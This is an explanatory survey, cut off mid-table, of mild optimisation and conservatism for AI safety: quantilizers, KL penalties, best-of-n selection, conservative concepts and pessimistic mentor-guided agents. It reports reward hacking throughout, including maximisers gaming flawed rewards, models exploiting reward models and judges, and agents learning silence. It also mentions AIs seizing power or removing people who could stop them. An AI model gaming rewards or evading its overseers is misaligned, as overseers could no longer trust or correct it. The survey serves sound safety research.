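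The limit also applies to building a maximiser. If people would do this once in a billion times, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 does it at most once in ten million. This protection depends on whose behaviour the designers use for the base distribution. Staff at an AI company build optimisers as part of their job, so a base distribution modelled on them would make building a maximiser much more likely.

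### How an ambitious task uses up the guarantee

According to MIRI, an agent that looks for good strategies rather than the best ones seems less likely to find extraordinary ones, which reduces both the benefits and the risks. In their agenda, Taylor and her colleagues describe the main problem as finding a base distribution that is safe to sample from and whose top 1% would probably solve the task.

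Let p be the probability that ordinary behaviour completes the task, and suppose the AI ranks every success above every failure. As long as q is at least p, the quantilizer succeeds with probability p/q. If users want a 90% chance of success, q has to be p/0.9, and any action can become up to 0.9/p times as likely as under ordinary behaviour. The table shows how this affects the probability of a catastrophe that ordinary behaviour causes once in a million times.

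| Ordinary behaviour succeeds | q for 90% success | Largest multiplier | Limit on the chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 time in 2 | 0.56 | 1.8 | 1.8 in a million |
| 1 in 100 | 0.011 | 90 | 9 in 100,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.00011 | 9,000 | 0.9% |
| 1 in a million | 0.0000011 | 900,000 | 90% |
| 1 in a billion | 0.0000000011 | 900 million | none |

The guarantee is useful for a task that people manage once in a hundred tries, but not for one they would manage once in a billion tries. In the second case, the multiplier is so large that the formula limits the probability to at most 900, and no probability can exceed 1 anyway.

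Users can lower the multiplier by accepting more failures. On the one-in-a-million task, a 1% chance of success needs a multiplier of only 10,000, which limits the chance of catastrophe to 1%. But changing q scales the chance of success and the limit on catastrophe by the same factor, so their ratio stays the same. If ordinary behaviour produces 10,000 successes for every catastrophe, the quantilizer guarantees at least that ratio. No choice of q can guarantee more successes than catastrophes if ordinary behaviour causes catastrophes more often than it completes the task.

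These are worst cases, which occur only if the catastrophic actions are among those that score best. If they are spread evenly through the ranking, their probability stays at one in a million. But seizing resources or power helps with most goals, so the worst case is realistic for an ambitious task. Designers would also have to know how safe ordinary behaviour is. To be 95% confident that its catastrophe rate is below one in a million, they would have to observe about three million ordinary actions without a catastrophe.

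The guarantee weakens quickly as projects get longer. If people get each of twenty steps right half the time, they get all twenty right about once in a million times, so a quantilizer that chooses a whole plan at once needs a multiplier of about 940,000 for 90% success. Choosing each step separately requires only a small multiplier per step, but the multipliers can compound. With q = 0.1 at each step, a disaster that requires a particular sequence of twenty actions can become 10<sup>20</sup> times as likely. Taylor showed that ordinary quantilizers do badly when they make repeated choices, and also when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected scores.

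A base distribution made from experts would raise p. But experts in a dangerous field may also be better at causing a catastrophe, so the guarantee depends on whether their success rate rises faster than their catastrophe rate.

### A few bits of choice

A critic on the Alignment Forum argued that a quantilizer is practically the same as a maximiser that must describe its plan in very few bits. Since n bits can single out one plan among 2<sup>n</sup>, a quantilizer with q = 2<sup>−n</sup> should score about as well as a maximiser limited to n bits, or log<sub>2</sub>(1/q), give or take a constant.

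Suppose the base distribution favours plans with short descriptions, so that any plan with an n-bit description has a probability of roughly 2<sup>−n</sup>. The best such plan then makes up about 2<sup>−n</sup> of the distribution, so a quantilizer with that q will pick it or something that scores as well. Conversely, in a numbered list of random draws from the base distribution, one of the first 2<sup>n</sup> or so will probably lie in the top 2<sup>−n</sup> of the distribution, and a maximiser can specify it by its number, which takes about n bits.

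The quantilizer with q = 0.011 has about 6.5 bits of choice, and the one for the one-in-a-billion task has about 30, roughly the information in six letters of the alphabet. MIRI had already considered controlling an AI by restricting its output and wasn't satisfied with the idea, so the critic judged quantilizers a failure.

This conclusion is too strong, because the argument shows only that the two agents would get similar scores, not that they would cause similar harm. Its first half also fails for many base distributions. "Build a profit maximiser" is a short description, but people who run corner shops hardly ever build one, and a quantilizer based on their behaviour would rarely build one either. The objection does show that little selection is needed to specify something powerful when the base distribution makes powerful plans easy to name.

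### When imitating or maximising is better

Taylor's guarantee assumes that the hidden cost is never negative. Carey (2019), in *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?*, examined what happens without that assumption. He divided an agent's true performance into an explicit reward, U, which designers write down, and an implicit reward, which they leave out. People demonstrate the task, and their average implicit loss is at most k. If the implicit reward is never positive, a quantilizer's true performance is at least

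$$\mathbb{E}[U] - \frac{k}{q}$$

In an invented example, people average 1 point of explicit reward and k is 0.1, so imitating them guarantees 0.9 points. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 that averages 5 points guarantees 5 − 1 = 4. Selecting more strictly, with q = 0.01, raises the average explicit reward to 8 points but lowers the guarantee to 8 − 10 = −2.

The results change if an action can have large hidden benefits. Suppose 90% of ordinary actions have a hidden benefit of 1 point and the other 10% have a hidden cost of 9, so the hidden effects average zero. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 might choose only from the costly 10%. Its expected hidden cost would then be 9, which exceeds the bound of ten times the average, or zero. Carey proved that if hidden gains and losses are both unlimited, only pure imitation has a guarantee. If hidden losses are limited and gains are not, the best guarantee comes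 from either imitating or maximising, depending on the numbers.

Quantilizing may guarantee nothing for ambitious tasks. A cure for cancer or a pivotal act could have enormous effects that the agent's designers never considered. If some of those effects could be good, the guarantee would not hold.

Carey also compared the methods in three simulated tasks with deliberately poor explicit rewards:

- In Mountain Car, the agent had to drive to a finishing line but earned reward for being far to the right. The maximiser parked on the right-hand hill.
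- In Hopper, a one-legged robot had to move forward but earned reward for leaning forward. The maximiser leaned over and fell.
- In Video Pinball, the agent earned the game's score, and the maximiser trapped the ball between two bumpers, where it bounced indefinitely. Carey counted this as a hidden loss.

The quantilizers outperformed the maximiser in all three tasks. The quantilizer with q = 0.01 did much better than plain imitation in Hopper, but the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two tasks. The theory had predicted the best result in Video Pinball, the only task in which hidden rewards were never positive.

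Carey pointed out that his quantilizers had only a sample of human behaviour and learned only an approximation of its best part. The top 1% of the 380 pinball demonstrations is about four games, compared with about 38 of the 3,835 demonstrations for Hopper. A quantilizer with a very small q needs a great deal of ordinary behaviour to learn from, and if successes are rare, the sample may not contain any.

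### Aiming for a target

*aspiration based non maximizing ai agent designs* describes agents that aim for a target instead of maximising. Their simplest goal is to make the expected value of some quantity equal to a given number. Suppose the target is 100 paper clips, and one plan is expected to produce 90 and another 120. The agent can follow the first with probability two thirds and the second with probability one third, for an expected total of 60 + 40 = 100.

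A plan to make as many paper clips as possible would pass a satisficer's threshold, but it misses a target of exactly 100 expected paper clips. Fixing the expected value doesn't rule out extreme outcomes, though. Doing nothing 99.99% of the time and making a million paper clips the other 0.01% also gives an expected total of 100. An exact target can even require an agent to fail on purpose. If the broom's target is a 95% chance of a full cauldron and its easy plan works 99% of the time, it must skip the plan and do nothing about 4% of the time.

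Many plans reach a target, so the designers wanted to choose a safe one. One of them preferred this to a quantilizer's random choice because unsafe plans might not be rare enough for a random choice to avoid them, and because ranking every possible plan might take too much computing in a complex world. His agents would compare plans by explicit safety criteria, such as how much power each plan gives the agent.

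This partly answers the bits objection, since the agent no longer uses its selection only to raise its score. It also makes safety depend on the criteria, some of which are the impact measures whose weights and baselines cause trouble. A critic added that a target doesn't remove conflicts over goals, because an AI with a target of only a few trillion paper clips might still get rid of people who could stop it. The designer agreed that the system would need some way to reject such a task, and described targets as a possible ingredient of safety, not a complete plan for it.

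### Where more searching stopped helping

Language models now provide evidence on how much optimisation is too much. In best-of-n sampling, a model writes n answers to a question, a second model, the reward model, scores them, and the user gets the highest-scoring one. A commenter on the LessWrong post *explained simply quantilizers* notes that this method has optimality properties similar to a quantilizer's.

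Best-of-n sampling has a guarantee similar to a quantilizer's. An answer can be chosen only if the model writes it, so n attempts make any answer at most n times as likely. But best-of-n needs a looser bound to reach the same chance of success. If one answer in a hundred is right and the reward model recognises it, a user needs 230 attempts for a 90% chance of success, while a quantilizer needs a multiplier of 90.

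Reward models make mistakes, and the more answers they choose from, the more their mistakes matter. Suppose an answer's true quality equals its rank on the reward model's scale, from 0 to 1, except that the top 5% are worthless answers that fool the reward model. The average true quality of the winner is

$$\frac{n}{n+1} \times 0.95^{\,n+1}$$

One answer averages 0.45 and the best of four averages 0.62. With 50 answers the average is 0.07, because there is a 92% chance that they include a worthless answer, which is then chosen. A quantilizer with q = 0.3 would average 0.69, but with q = 0.05 it would pick only worthless answers. A harder search would make a flawed impact measure fail in the same way. If the reward model had no flaw, more answers would always help, and the best of 50 would average 0.98.

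Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) proved in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* that, under their assumptions, true quality either moves in one direction or changes direction exactly once as the number of attempts, n, grows. Where quality rises and then falls, they call the n at which it peaks the hacking threshold. In one experiment, they made the reward model wrong about the top 5% of 60,000 answers. From about 50 attempts onward, choosing at random with a preference for high scores gave true quality about 10% higher than always taking the top-scoring answer.

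To find the threshold exactly, people need a sample of answers whose true quality they know, including some that the reward model rates highly. Such a sample is easy to get for summaries of a text, but for plans to cure a disease, people would have to tell the good plans from those that only look good. If they could do that reliably, they would have less need for a mild optimiser.

*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) contains a worst-case result. If ε is the reward model's typical error, there are cases in which the winner falls short of the best achievable performance by at least

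$$0.95 \times \sqrt{\frac{n\,\varepsilon^2}{32}}$$

With an error of 0.1 points, this comes to about 0.05 points at 8 attempts and 0.38 at 512.

Newer experiments show the fall in practice. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) had a small Llama model write up to 512 answers to each of a large set of problems. As a possible remedy, they trained a second network to predict the reward model's internal state on typical answers. They treated its prediction error as a sign that an answer was unfamiliar and subtracted the error from the reward. The table gives the percentage of correct answers at the best number of attempts and at 512.

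| Method | School mathematics (GSM8K) | Harder mathematics (MATH-500) | Varied reasoning (BigBench-Hard) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone | 79.3, then 71.5 | 11.5, then 8.5 | 17.3, then 1.7 |
| Reward minus unfamiliarity | 82.6, then 81.1 | 12.3, then 10.1 | 18.5, then 11.0 |
| Familiarity alone | 81.3, then 80.3 | 13.6, then 11.9 | 22.9, then 22.1 |

Choosing among 512 answers takes only nine bits of selection, but on BigBench-Hard it reduced the model's accuracy by nine tenths from its peak. On the two harder sets, ignoring the reward model and choosing the most familiar answer worked best.

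One example shows why. Asked about three people's laundry, the model wrote a long step-by-step answer that made a mistake and didn't follow the required format. The reward model ranked it first out of 1,000, but the penalty for unfamiliarity moved it down to 996th. On another question, the penalty moved a short correct answer from 976th to first. Caution had no downside here because the right answers to these problems look ordinary, which may not be true of a cure that nobody has found.

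### Whether closeness to a reference model gives safety

Developers also train models to earn higher rewards, and a common precaution is to keep the trained model near a reference model, usually an earlier version of itself. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), this keeps the model in the region where the reward model learned its job. The trained model, π, maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] - \beta\, D_{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{ref}), \qquad D_{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{ref}) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\!\left[\ln \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{ref}(y)}\right]$$

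where r is the reward, β is the weight of the penalty, and y is an answer. D<sub>KL</sub>, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, measures in units called nats how far the model has moved from the reference. For a quantilizer it is ln(1/q), since every action it keeps becomes 1/q times as likely. With q = 0.011 that is 4.5 nats.

A quantilizer limits how much more likely each action can become, while a limit on KL divergence constrains only an average across actions. Suppose the reference model does something catastrophic one time in a billion. A trained model that does it 10% of the time and otherwise behaves normally diverges from the reference model by only about 1.75 nats. A quantilizer with the same divergence has q = 0.17, and it would do the catastrophic thing at most six times in a billion.

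*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) notes that the penalty for diverging from the reference model limits how much a model changes, but not in which direction. Cheating stays rare if the reference model rarely cheats and the divergence is small. A quantilizer relies on much the same condition, and in both cases an ambitious task makes it harder to meet, because a model must diverge far from the reference to do something the reference almost never does.

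A heavier penalty for departing from the reference model also preserves that model's faults. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) explains that if the reference model sometimes gives bad answers, the model that best balances reward and closeness to it does too, so training that model to give fewer bad answers lowers its combined score for reward and closeness.

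How well closeness works depends on the reward model's errors. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) distinguished light-tailed errors, where huge mistakes are vanishingly rare, from heavy-tailed ones, where they are merely uncommon. Suppose a reward model overrates one in a trillion of the original model's answers by a million points. If training makes the model give such answers once in a thousand times, its average reward rises by 1,000 points, but it diverges from the original by only 0.02 nats and is no more useful. If the error on those answers were 28 points, as it might be with a light tail, the average reward would rise by less than 0.03 points.

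Kwa and colleagues proved that weakening the penalty can bring large real improvements when errors are light-tailed. The reward models they measured seemed to have light tails, but they warned that future sources of reward might not.

Experiments in 2026 were not encouraging. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), researchers trained a Llama model to satisfy a judge model and used a stronger judge to check the results. They tried penalty weights of 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1, as well as no penalty. The model exploited the first judge's weaknesses to a similar extent at every weight. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reports that some developers have stopped using the penalty.

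A deeper problem is that the reference is usually a model that imitates people and only approximates their behaviour. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, argued that an advanced agent could exploit the difference. An ideal imitator is uncertain how people would act in situations it has never seen. It can't exclude the hypothesis that people behave normally until some new kind of event occurs and then do whatever earns the most reward. If that hypothesis has a short description, the imitator gives it an appreciable probability, and an agent can adopt the reward-seeking behaviour with only a small, one-off increase in its divergence from the imitator. More training data hardly helps, because simple new events keep occurring.

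This strengthens the bits objection. A quantilizer based on a learned imitation of shopkeepers might be vulnerable to dangerous plans that have short descriptions, even if one based on real shopkeepers is not.

Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument with Mixtral, a language model. Their agents played a teacher in a conversation and were rewarded when the student's replies sounded positive. Each agent's total divergence over the conversation was limited to 10 or 20 nats. The agents learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the teacher tended to produce an empty reply from the student, which counted as neutral and received half the maximum reward. Most of the divergence came in the first few turns, and staying silent after that added almost none.

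Another language model compared the conversations and preferred the untrained model's conversations to the 10-nat agent's 85% of the time, and to the 20-nat agent's 89% of the time. A budget of 10 nats allows behaviour that the reference would show about once in 22,000 times. The researchers doubted that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who stays silent when a student says "I didn't want to bother you."

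The experiment shows that a model can stay close to its reference by the usual measure while behaving in a way that hardly any person would, though it used only one crude reward and the resulting silence was not a catastrophe. Cohen and colleagues proposed a more pessimistic reference, which gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible hypothesis about people would give it. An agent near that reference would almost never do what people never do, but it would sometimes have to ask for help, and nobody knows how to compute the reference efficiently. They conceded that keeping an agent from radically inhuman behaviour could limit what a superhuman intelligence achieves. They hoped for "decently superhuman" performance and didn't claim to know how to get the best.

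## Conservatism and solutions nobody has tried

A conservative concept limits what an AI produces, and conservative planning limits how it does so. An AI can have either without the other. With only a conservative concept of a burrito, it might assemble an ordinary burrito atom by atom. With only conservative planning, it might cook in an ordinary kitchen but use a filling nobody has tried.

### Seven numbers and four rules

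In Arbital's number example, the teacher accepts 3, 5, 13 and 19 and rejects 4, 14 and 28. Several rules fit these answers. Suppose the teacher is thinking of odd primes. The table shows what each rule includes among the numbers from 1 to 100, apart from the four the teacher accepted.

| Rule | Correct new numbers | Wrong numbers |
|---|---|---|
| All odd numbers | 20 | 26 |
| Odd numbers from 3 to 19 | 3 | 2 |
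| Primes from 3 to 19 | 3 | 0 |
| Only 3, 5, 13 and 19 | 0 | 0 |

Narrowing "all odd numbers" to the range from 3 to 19 removes 24 of the 26 wrong numbers, but also 17 of the 20 correct new ones. Listing only the four examples removes every wrong number, but also every correct new one. The learner can't tell which rule is best, because the teacher's answers fit all four rules. If the teacher had meant "all odd numbers", a narrower rule would have excluded only correct numbers.

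The learner therefore has to balance narrowness against simplicity. Suppose it gives a rule 1 point of complexity for "all odd numbers", 5 for the odd numbers from 3 to 19 and 10 for the list of four numbers, plus s points for each number from 1 to 100 that the rule lets in. The totals are 1 + 50s, 5 + 9s and 10 + 4s. The range from 3 to 19 has the lowest total when s is between about 0.1 and 1. If s is smaller, the learner picks "all odd numbers" and generalises too far, while a larger s makes it pick the list and only memorise. Designers have to choose s without knowing the right answer, much as they have to choose the weight of an impact penalty.

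### The sixth burrito

A safe burrito and a poisoned one can look identical to a camera. Arbital therefore proposes that the AI learn a narrow concept of the objects that cause the images, rather than of the images themselves. Such a concept would exclude poisoned burritos, whatever the poison.

It would also exclude some good burritos. If all five burritos contain beans, the AI might refuse to make one without beans for someone allergic to them. Users could add a beanless burrito to the examples, but they would have to notice the problem first.

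A narrow concept can also make a bad goal less strange without making it good. One early proposal was to train an AI on smiling faces as examples of what to bring about. An AI with a simple concept of a smile might turn all the matter it can reach into microscopic smiley faces. With a conservative concept, it might produce smiles only on real people who feel pleasure, and with conservative planning, it might do this by giving them existing drugs such as heroin. According to Arbital, this is closer to the intended goal but not a solution.

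### When no approved method works

Conservative planning hardly interferes with a task when a familiar method works. In another of Arbital's examples, an AI watches people in a computer game walk around, and then has to move a box to the end of a room. It can fly, but it walks because the people walked, and it still gets the box there.

A cancer that nobody can cure is a harder case. Healthy people are common, so the AI has plenty of examples of success and can use a narrow concept of "cured". But every approved treatment has failed, so staying close to approved treatments won't produce a cure. If the task is to upload researchers and run them as software, the AI has no examples of the result either.

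How much this matters depends on how the AI describes its plans. Testing a compound in cells, then in mice and then in patients is a routine series of steps, even if the compound is new. Each line of a computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis would likewise follow familiar rules of logic, even if the combination of ideas were new. An AI that judged each step separately could therefore reach a new solution. But a chemist could also make a new nerve agent by routine steps. An AI that judged only the steps might accept both the drug and the nerve agent, while one that rejected all new compounds would reject both.

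### Flagging unfamiliar steps

Yudkowsky did not want to forbid every new method. Arbital's page says that the point isn't to cripple the AI's abilities, and that a conservative planner would prefer familiar methods other things being equal. Taken literally, this preference wouldn't make the AI less capable, because the AI would abandon a familiar method whenever a new one was better. But it would also offer little protection. If a flaw in the impact measure gave the highest score to a plan for taking stars apart to make pink cars, other things would not be equal, and the preference would not stop the AI from choosing that plan.

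He therefore suggested that the AI could flag unfamiliar steps for its users to check. If building a burrito with a nanomachine had a lower impact than any other method, the AI could ask them to approve that step. In his list of open problems, Yudkowsky also wanted the AI to ask before it developed any new technology or took over new resources.

Flagging unfamiliar steps instead of forbidding them can preserve much of the AI's usefulness. Suppose a plan has 100 steps and each has an independent 1% chance of being unfamiliar. An AI that forbids unfamiliar steps rejects 63% of such plans, while one that flags them asks an average of one question per plan. However, users then have to judge steps they may not be able to understand.

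Arbital also warns that a powerful search might find a dangerous plan that still counts as conservative. One proposed remedy is to treat a plan as exceptional if it is the only familiar-looking one with the special property the AI is searching for. Suppose only one of a million ordinary-looking molecules scores as a cure. The rule would flag that molecule whether it was a real cure or scored well only because of a flaw in the scoring. The rule might also flag everything the AI plans, since being planned by the AI is itself a special property.

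### Christiano's case for ordinary learning

Paul Christiano objected in the comments on Yudkowsky's list that conservatism would leave an AI at a significant disadvantage compared with a non-conservative one. He thought it more natural to start by making AIs good at imitating people. He also expected an AI to learn caution the way it learns other things, for example by learning to avoid plans with huge side effects if people reject such plans.

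For the burrito, Christiano (2016) suggested that the AI should consider many possible meanings of "burrito" and make whatever is most likely to be one. Suppose it gives a 60% probability to "a tortilla with a filling that people can safely eat" and 40% to "anything that looks like a filled tortilla". A safe burrito fits both meanings, so its probability of being a burrito is 100%, while a poisoned one fits only the looser meaning, so its probability is 40%. The AI therefore makes the safe burrito without a rule about narrowness.

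This works only if the AI has thought of the intended meaning. Yudkowsky replied that if the good examples were fresh and the bad ones stale, the AI might make something far fresher than any real burrito. Or it might learn how people recognise burritos and make a weird object that they feel certain is one. He accepted that Christiano's method might make an AI with enough imagination conservative, but he thought it might be easier to build conservatism directly into an AI only slightly more capable than people.

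In a later comment, Christiano (2016) saw no hope of getting an AI to extend the concept of a burrito correctly from examples alone. He hoped instead to use a judge, a process that could test whether something really was a burrito. An AI rewarded by a good judge would learn to make things that were definitely burritos. Yudkowsky asked what would happen if the judge's builders didn't know about a poison, or if the AI seized control of its own reward.

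Christiano answered that the judge might need to be only modestly more powerful than the AI. If it checked 1% of the burritos, it could use 50 times as much computing on each as the AI had, and the total computing would rise by only half. He still considered the judge the biggest open problem in his approach. A judge for a new drug would be harder to build, because it would have to recognise harms no earlier drug had caused.

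Yudkowsky gave his most general argument for conservatism when a reader asked whether a conservative concept was just a simple classifier that avoided false positives. He replied that the training data may be ambiguous in ways nobody knows about, so the AI may not have the information to work out what people meant. It therefore has to stay very close to the approved examples.

Another reader had proposed penalising false positives 100 times as heavily as false negatives, and also penalising complexity. The number example shows why this may not help. All four rules classify the seven training numbers correctly, so none has false positives to penalise. Only the complexity penalty distinguishes them, and it favours "all odd numbers".

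Recent evidence also suggests that caution is harder to learn than competence. Slutzky and Slor (2026), in *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?*, trained a neural network to fly a simulated quadcopter and a language model to do customer-management work. Each learned by imitating either a safe or an unsafe teacher. The two teachers were about equally easy to imitate on the training tasks, but the safe one was considerably harder to imitate on new tasks. They argue that this is partly inherent, because how to do a task safely depends on the task in a more complicated way than how to do it at all. This weakens Christiano's case, though it doesn't show that built-in conservatism would do better.

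### The pessimistic agent

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, designed an agent that is cautious about anything its experience leaves uncertain. It considers many models of how the world works and gives each a probability. It then selects the most probable models, in order, until their total probability exceeds a number β, such as 0.95. Finally, it chooses the policy, or way of acting, that does best in the worst of these models:

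$$\pi^{\beta} = \arg\max_{\pi}\; \min_{\nu \in \mathcal{M}^{\beta}} V_{\nu}^{\pi}$$

Here π is a policy, 𝓜<sup>β</sup> is the set of selected models, ν is one model in that set, and V is the policy's expected reward if ν is true. In this invented example, the agent chooses between a familiar treatment and a new drug.

| Model of the world | Probability | Reward from familiar treatment | Reward from new drug |
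|---|---|---|---|
| The drug works well | 60% | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| The drug works fairly well | 32% | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| The drug causes a disaster | 8% | 0.3 | 0 |

The drug has an expected reward of about 0.73, so an ordinary maximiser would choose it. With β at 0.9, the pessimistic agent would too, because the first two models cover 92% of the probability and the drug's worst reward in them is 0.6. With β at 0.95, the agent also has to consider the model in which the drug is disastrous, so it chooses the familiar treatment.

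Such an agent would explore very little on its own, so Cohen and Hutter gave it a mentor, either a person or a program known to be safe. At each step, the agent draws one model of the world and one model of the mentor at random, according to their probabilities, and uses them to estimate how much reward the mentor would earn. The mentor chooses the action if this estimate exceeds the agent's own best worst-case reward by more than a random margin, or if that worst-case reward is zero.

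Cohen and Hutter proved that in the long run the agent does at least as well as its mentor, while asking for help less and less often. They also proved a safety result about events that have never happened. If E is such an event, and is simple enough for the agent's models to recognise, the probability that the agent never causes E before the mentor does is at least

$$1 - \frac{1-\beta}{c_E\, w}$$

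where w is the probability the agent initially gives to the true model of the world. The proof uses a variant of the true model in which everything is the same until E happens, after which all rewards are zero. The number c<sub>E</sub> is the variant's probability divided by the true model's. Until E happens, no evidence can distinguish the two. A sufficiently pessimistic agent therefore keeps the variant in its set and avoids causing E. Its designers don't need to have thought of E, just as they wouldn't need to have thought of every poison.

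The required pessimism can be extreme. If w is 0.01 and c<sub>E</sub> is 0.001, a 99% guarantee requires a β of 0.9999999. Cohen and Hutter point out that a long period under the mentor's control could raise w. But even if w were close to 1, β would have to be 0.99999, and any model with a probability above one in 100,000 could then stop a plan.

The theorem applies to good events as well as bad ones. Treating a patient with an entirely new kind of drug has also never happened, so a sufficiently pessimistic agent would leave it to the mentor, who may have no idea which drug to try.

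The performance guarantee is also weak. It holds only in the limit, with no bound on how long the agent takes to match its mentor. The full calculation is intractable. Cohen and Hutter proved that the agent can outperform its mentor, but only for a toy example in which the mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between heads, which earns 1, and tails, which earns 0.5. The agent learns to choose heads more than half the time.

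They argued informally that the agent would often outperform people elsewhere. A 99% pessimistic agent could use any pattern that the evidence supports with 99% confidence, and people probably miss many of these. This could be valuable in medicine, where old records may contain patterns nobody has noticed. But using such patterns requires less pessimism than the safety guarantee in the example above, and this approach helps less with a technology that has no records.

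Cohen and colleagues summarised the principle behind their pessimistic reference model as "Don't do anything I might never do". But there may be no policy close enough to such a reference, in which case the agent would not be allowed to do anything.

### How often the mentor must go first

Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, proposed a simpler pessimistic agent. Its real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but it believes that a reward of −L is possible, where L is a large number. Once it has become used to high rewards, it has little to gain from anything new and a great deal to lose. If the agent gives probability p to receiving −L forever, its expected reward is at most

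$$1 - (L+1)\,p$$

A mentor takes over when the expected reward falls to −1 or below. When L is 999, a 1 in 500 chance of disaster is enough.

Ebtekar and Cohen proved that, over T steps, the number of steps on which this agent does noticeably worse than its best mentor grows only slightly faster than T<sup>2/3</sup>, so a thousand times as many steps bring roughly a hundred times as many such steps. On the schedule in the proof, if the agent values each future reward 1% less per step of delay, mentors still control it about 70% of the time after a million steps and about 4% of the time after a trillion.

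The safety result depends on how simple an event is to describe. Let K(E) be the length, in bits, of the shortest program that recognises event E. The agent can cause E for the nth time only if

$$n \log_2^2(n+1) > \frac{L}{2^{K(E)+C}}$$

where C is a fixed constant. If L is at least 2<sup>K(E)+C</sup>, the agent never causes E before a mentor does. Protection against disasters with longer descriptions requires a larger L, which also makes the agent slower to do harmless things.

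Suppose designers want protection against a disaster whose description is 10 bits longer than that of making a burrito. The right-hand side for burritos is then 1,024. Mentors have to make at least the first 37 burritos before the agent may make one, so the agent could not make the sixth. If the disaster's description is 20 bits longer, mentors have to make about 6,500.

Ebtekar and Cohen acknowledge that the agent does not distinguish good new events from bad ones. They write that if a result requires superhuman ability that the mentors lack, the agent can't achieve it either. They suggest using more powerful or adventurous mentors, if somebody can verify that these are safe. But a mentor able to find a new cure would need to be a safe and very capable AI, which is what the designers were trying to build. The exact agent is also impossible to compute, and Ebtekar and Cohen have not yet tested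 an approximation.

### What caution costs in experiments

Danesh, Trinh and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*, studied when an AI should hand control to an expert. The AI had mastered one set of tasks, then faced unfamiliar versions of them in 19 settings, including mazes, video games and robot manipulation. Its score was the task reward minus a penalty for using the expert's help, so asking too often and failing alone both lowered it.

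One method closely resembled a conservative concept. It represented the AI's observations as points in a mathematical space, fitted the smallest possible sphere around the training examples, and called the expert when a new observation fell outside the sphere. In 10 of the 19 settings, this did significantly worse than simply calling the expert when the AI had low confidence in its next action. Calling at random, at a well-chosen rate, also beat more sophisticated methods in several settings.

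No method was best in more than three settings. In 10 settings, performance improved substantially when Danesh and colleagues replaced the method with a rule trained on the test tasks with the expert present. The AIs therefore lost a lot of reward by misjudging when they needed help. All these tasks had an expert who could do them, but a search for an unknown cure would have no such expert.

Caution can also help discovery. In *Conformal Policy Control*, Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026) had a language model improve sequences of 32 symbols, a simplified version of designing biological molecules. Like a quantilizer, their method limits how much more likely each choice can be than it is under a safe model. It uses data to set this limit so that the share of infeasible sequences stays below a level the user chooses.

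Without a limit, more than 80% of the model's sequences became infeasible. Limits that still let more than 60% become infeasible gave slightly better final results than no limit, probably because the model wasted fewer trials. A 60% failure rate is acceptable when each failure wastes only one trial, but not when a failed step could cause a catastrophe.

Other experiments show a more direct tradeoff between caution and reward. *Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gave agents a budget for unsafe behaviour and tested them on tasks unlike those in training. With the paper's method, agents earned consistently more reward as the budget grew, and smaller budgets made them more cautious, potentially at the expense of reward.

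An agent with a mentor can ask about unfamiliar situations. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) describes an agent that acts alone only when its situation is close to one it has already asked about. The aim is to avoid catastrophe nearly as well as the mentor would.

*Learning When Not to Learn* (2025) considers an agent that has no mentor to ask and can avoid a risky action only by declining to act. The upper bound on its lost reward depends on how often it meets very unfamiliar inputs, and grows exponentially with the number of features needed to describe an input. Describing a drug molecule takes many features, so the bound would be too loose to tell us much about a search for a cure. If every promising molecule were very unlike the known ones, the agent could avoid irreparable mistakes by declining to try any of them.

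## When the safety properties obstruct one another

Proponents of task-directed AGI wanted it to have all the safety properties, so that each would make up for flaws in the others. But a plan that meets one requirement may break another, and adding a requirement can push the AI towards a worse plan.

### Why low impact and mildness need each other

Arbital's page on mild optimisation warns that an AI that minimises its impact as hard as it can would tend to exploit even a subtle flaw in the impact measure. A mild AI is less likely to do so, but without an impact penalty it might settle on an easy but disastrous plan.

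An invented example shows how each property helps the other. An AI that has to paint a car considers plans in random order, and all of them would work. Their impacts are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and any plan above 90 is a disaster. The impact measure's only flaw is that it gives a score of 0 to one disastrous plan in every 1,000.

- A mild AI with no impact penalty takes the first plan it considers, which is a disaster about 10% of the time.
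- An AI that compares 999 plans and takes the one with the lowest score causes a disaster 63% of the time, because that is how often the 999 include a plan with the flaw.
- An AI that takes the first plan scoring below 5 causes a disaster only 2% of the time.

The combination works less well if the developers demand a very low impact:

| AI accepts the first plan scoring below | Plans it considers on average | Chance of disaster |
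|---|---|---|
| 90 | 1.1 | 0.1% |
| 50 | 2 | 0.2% |
| 5 | 20 | 2% |
| 0.1 | 500 | 50% |

A stricter impact limit reduces the impact of the ordinary plans that pass, but it also makes the AI search longer for an acceptable plan, which mild optimisation is meant to prevent.

An AI may also find real flaws in an impact measure more easily than random ones. Arbital's page on low impact points out that when a penalty rules out an AI's top-ranked plan, the next best may be almost the same plan, changed just enough that the measure misses its impact.

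The properties also may not fail independently. If three checks each miss one disaster in ten, and do so independently, together they miss one in a thousand. But an AI that mistakes self-copying paint for ordinary paint will consider it low-impact, familiar and easy to use, so that one mistake makes all three checks fail.

### A painter, a robot and a guarded car

The properties can conflict even when every measurement is correct. In this invented example, an AI has three ways to make a car pink:

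| Plan | Chance of success | Impact | Uses only familiar steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hire a painter | 0.92 | 3 | Yes |
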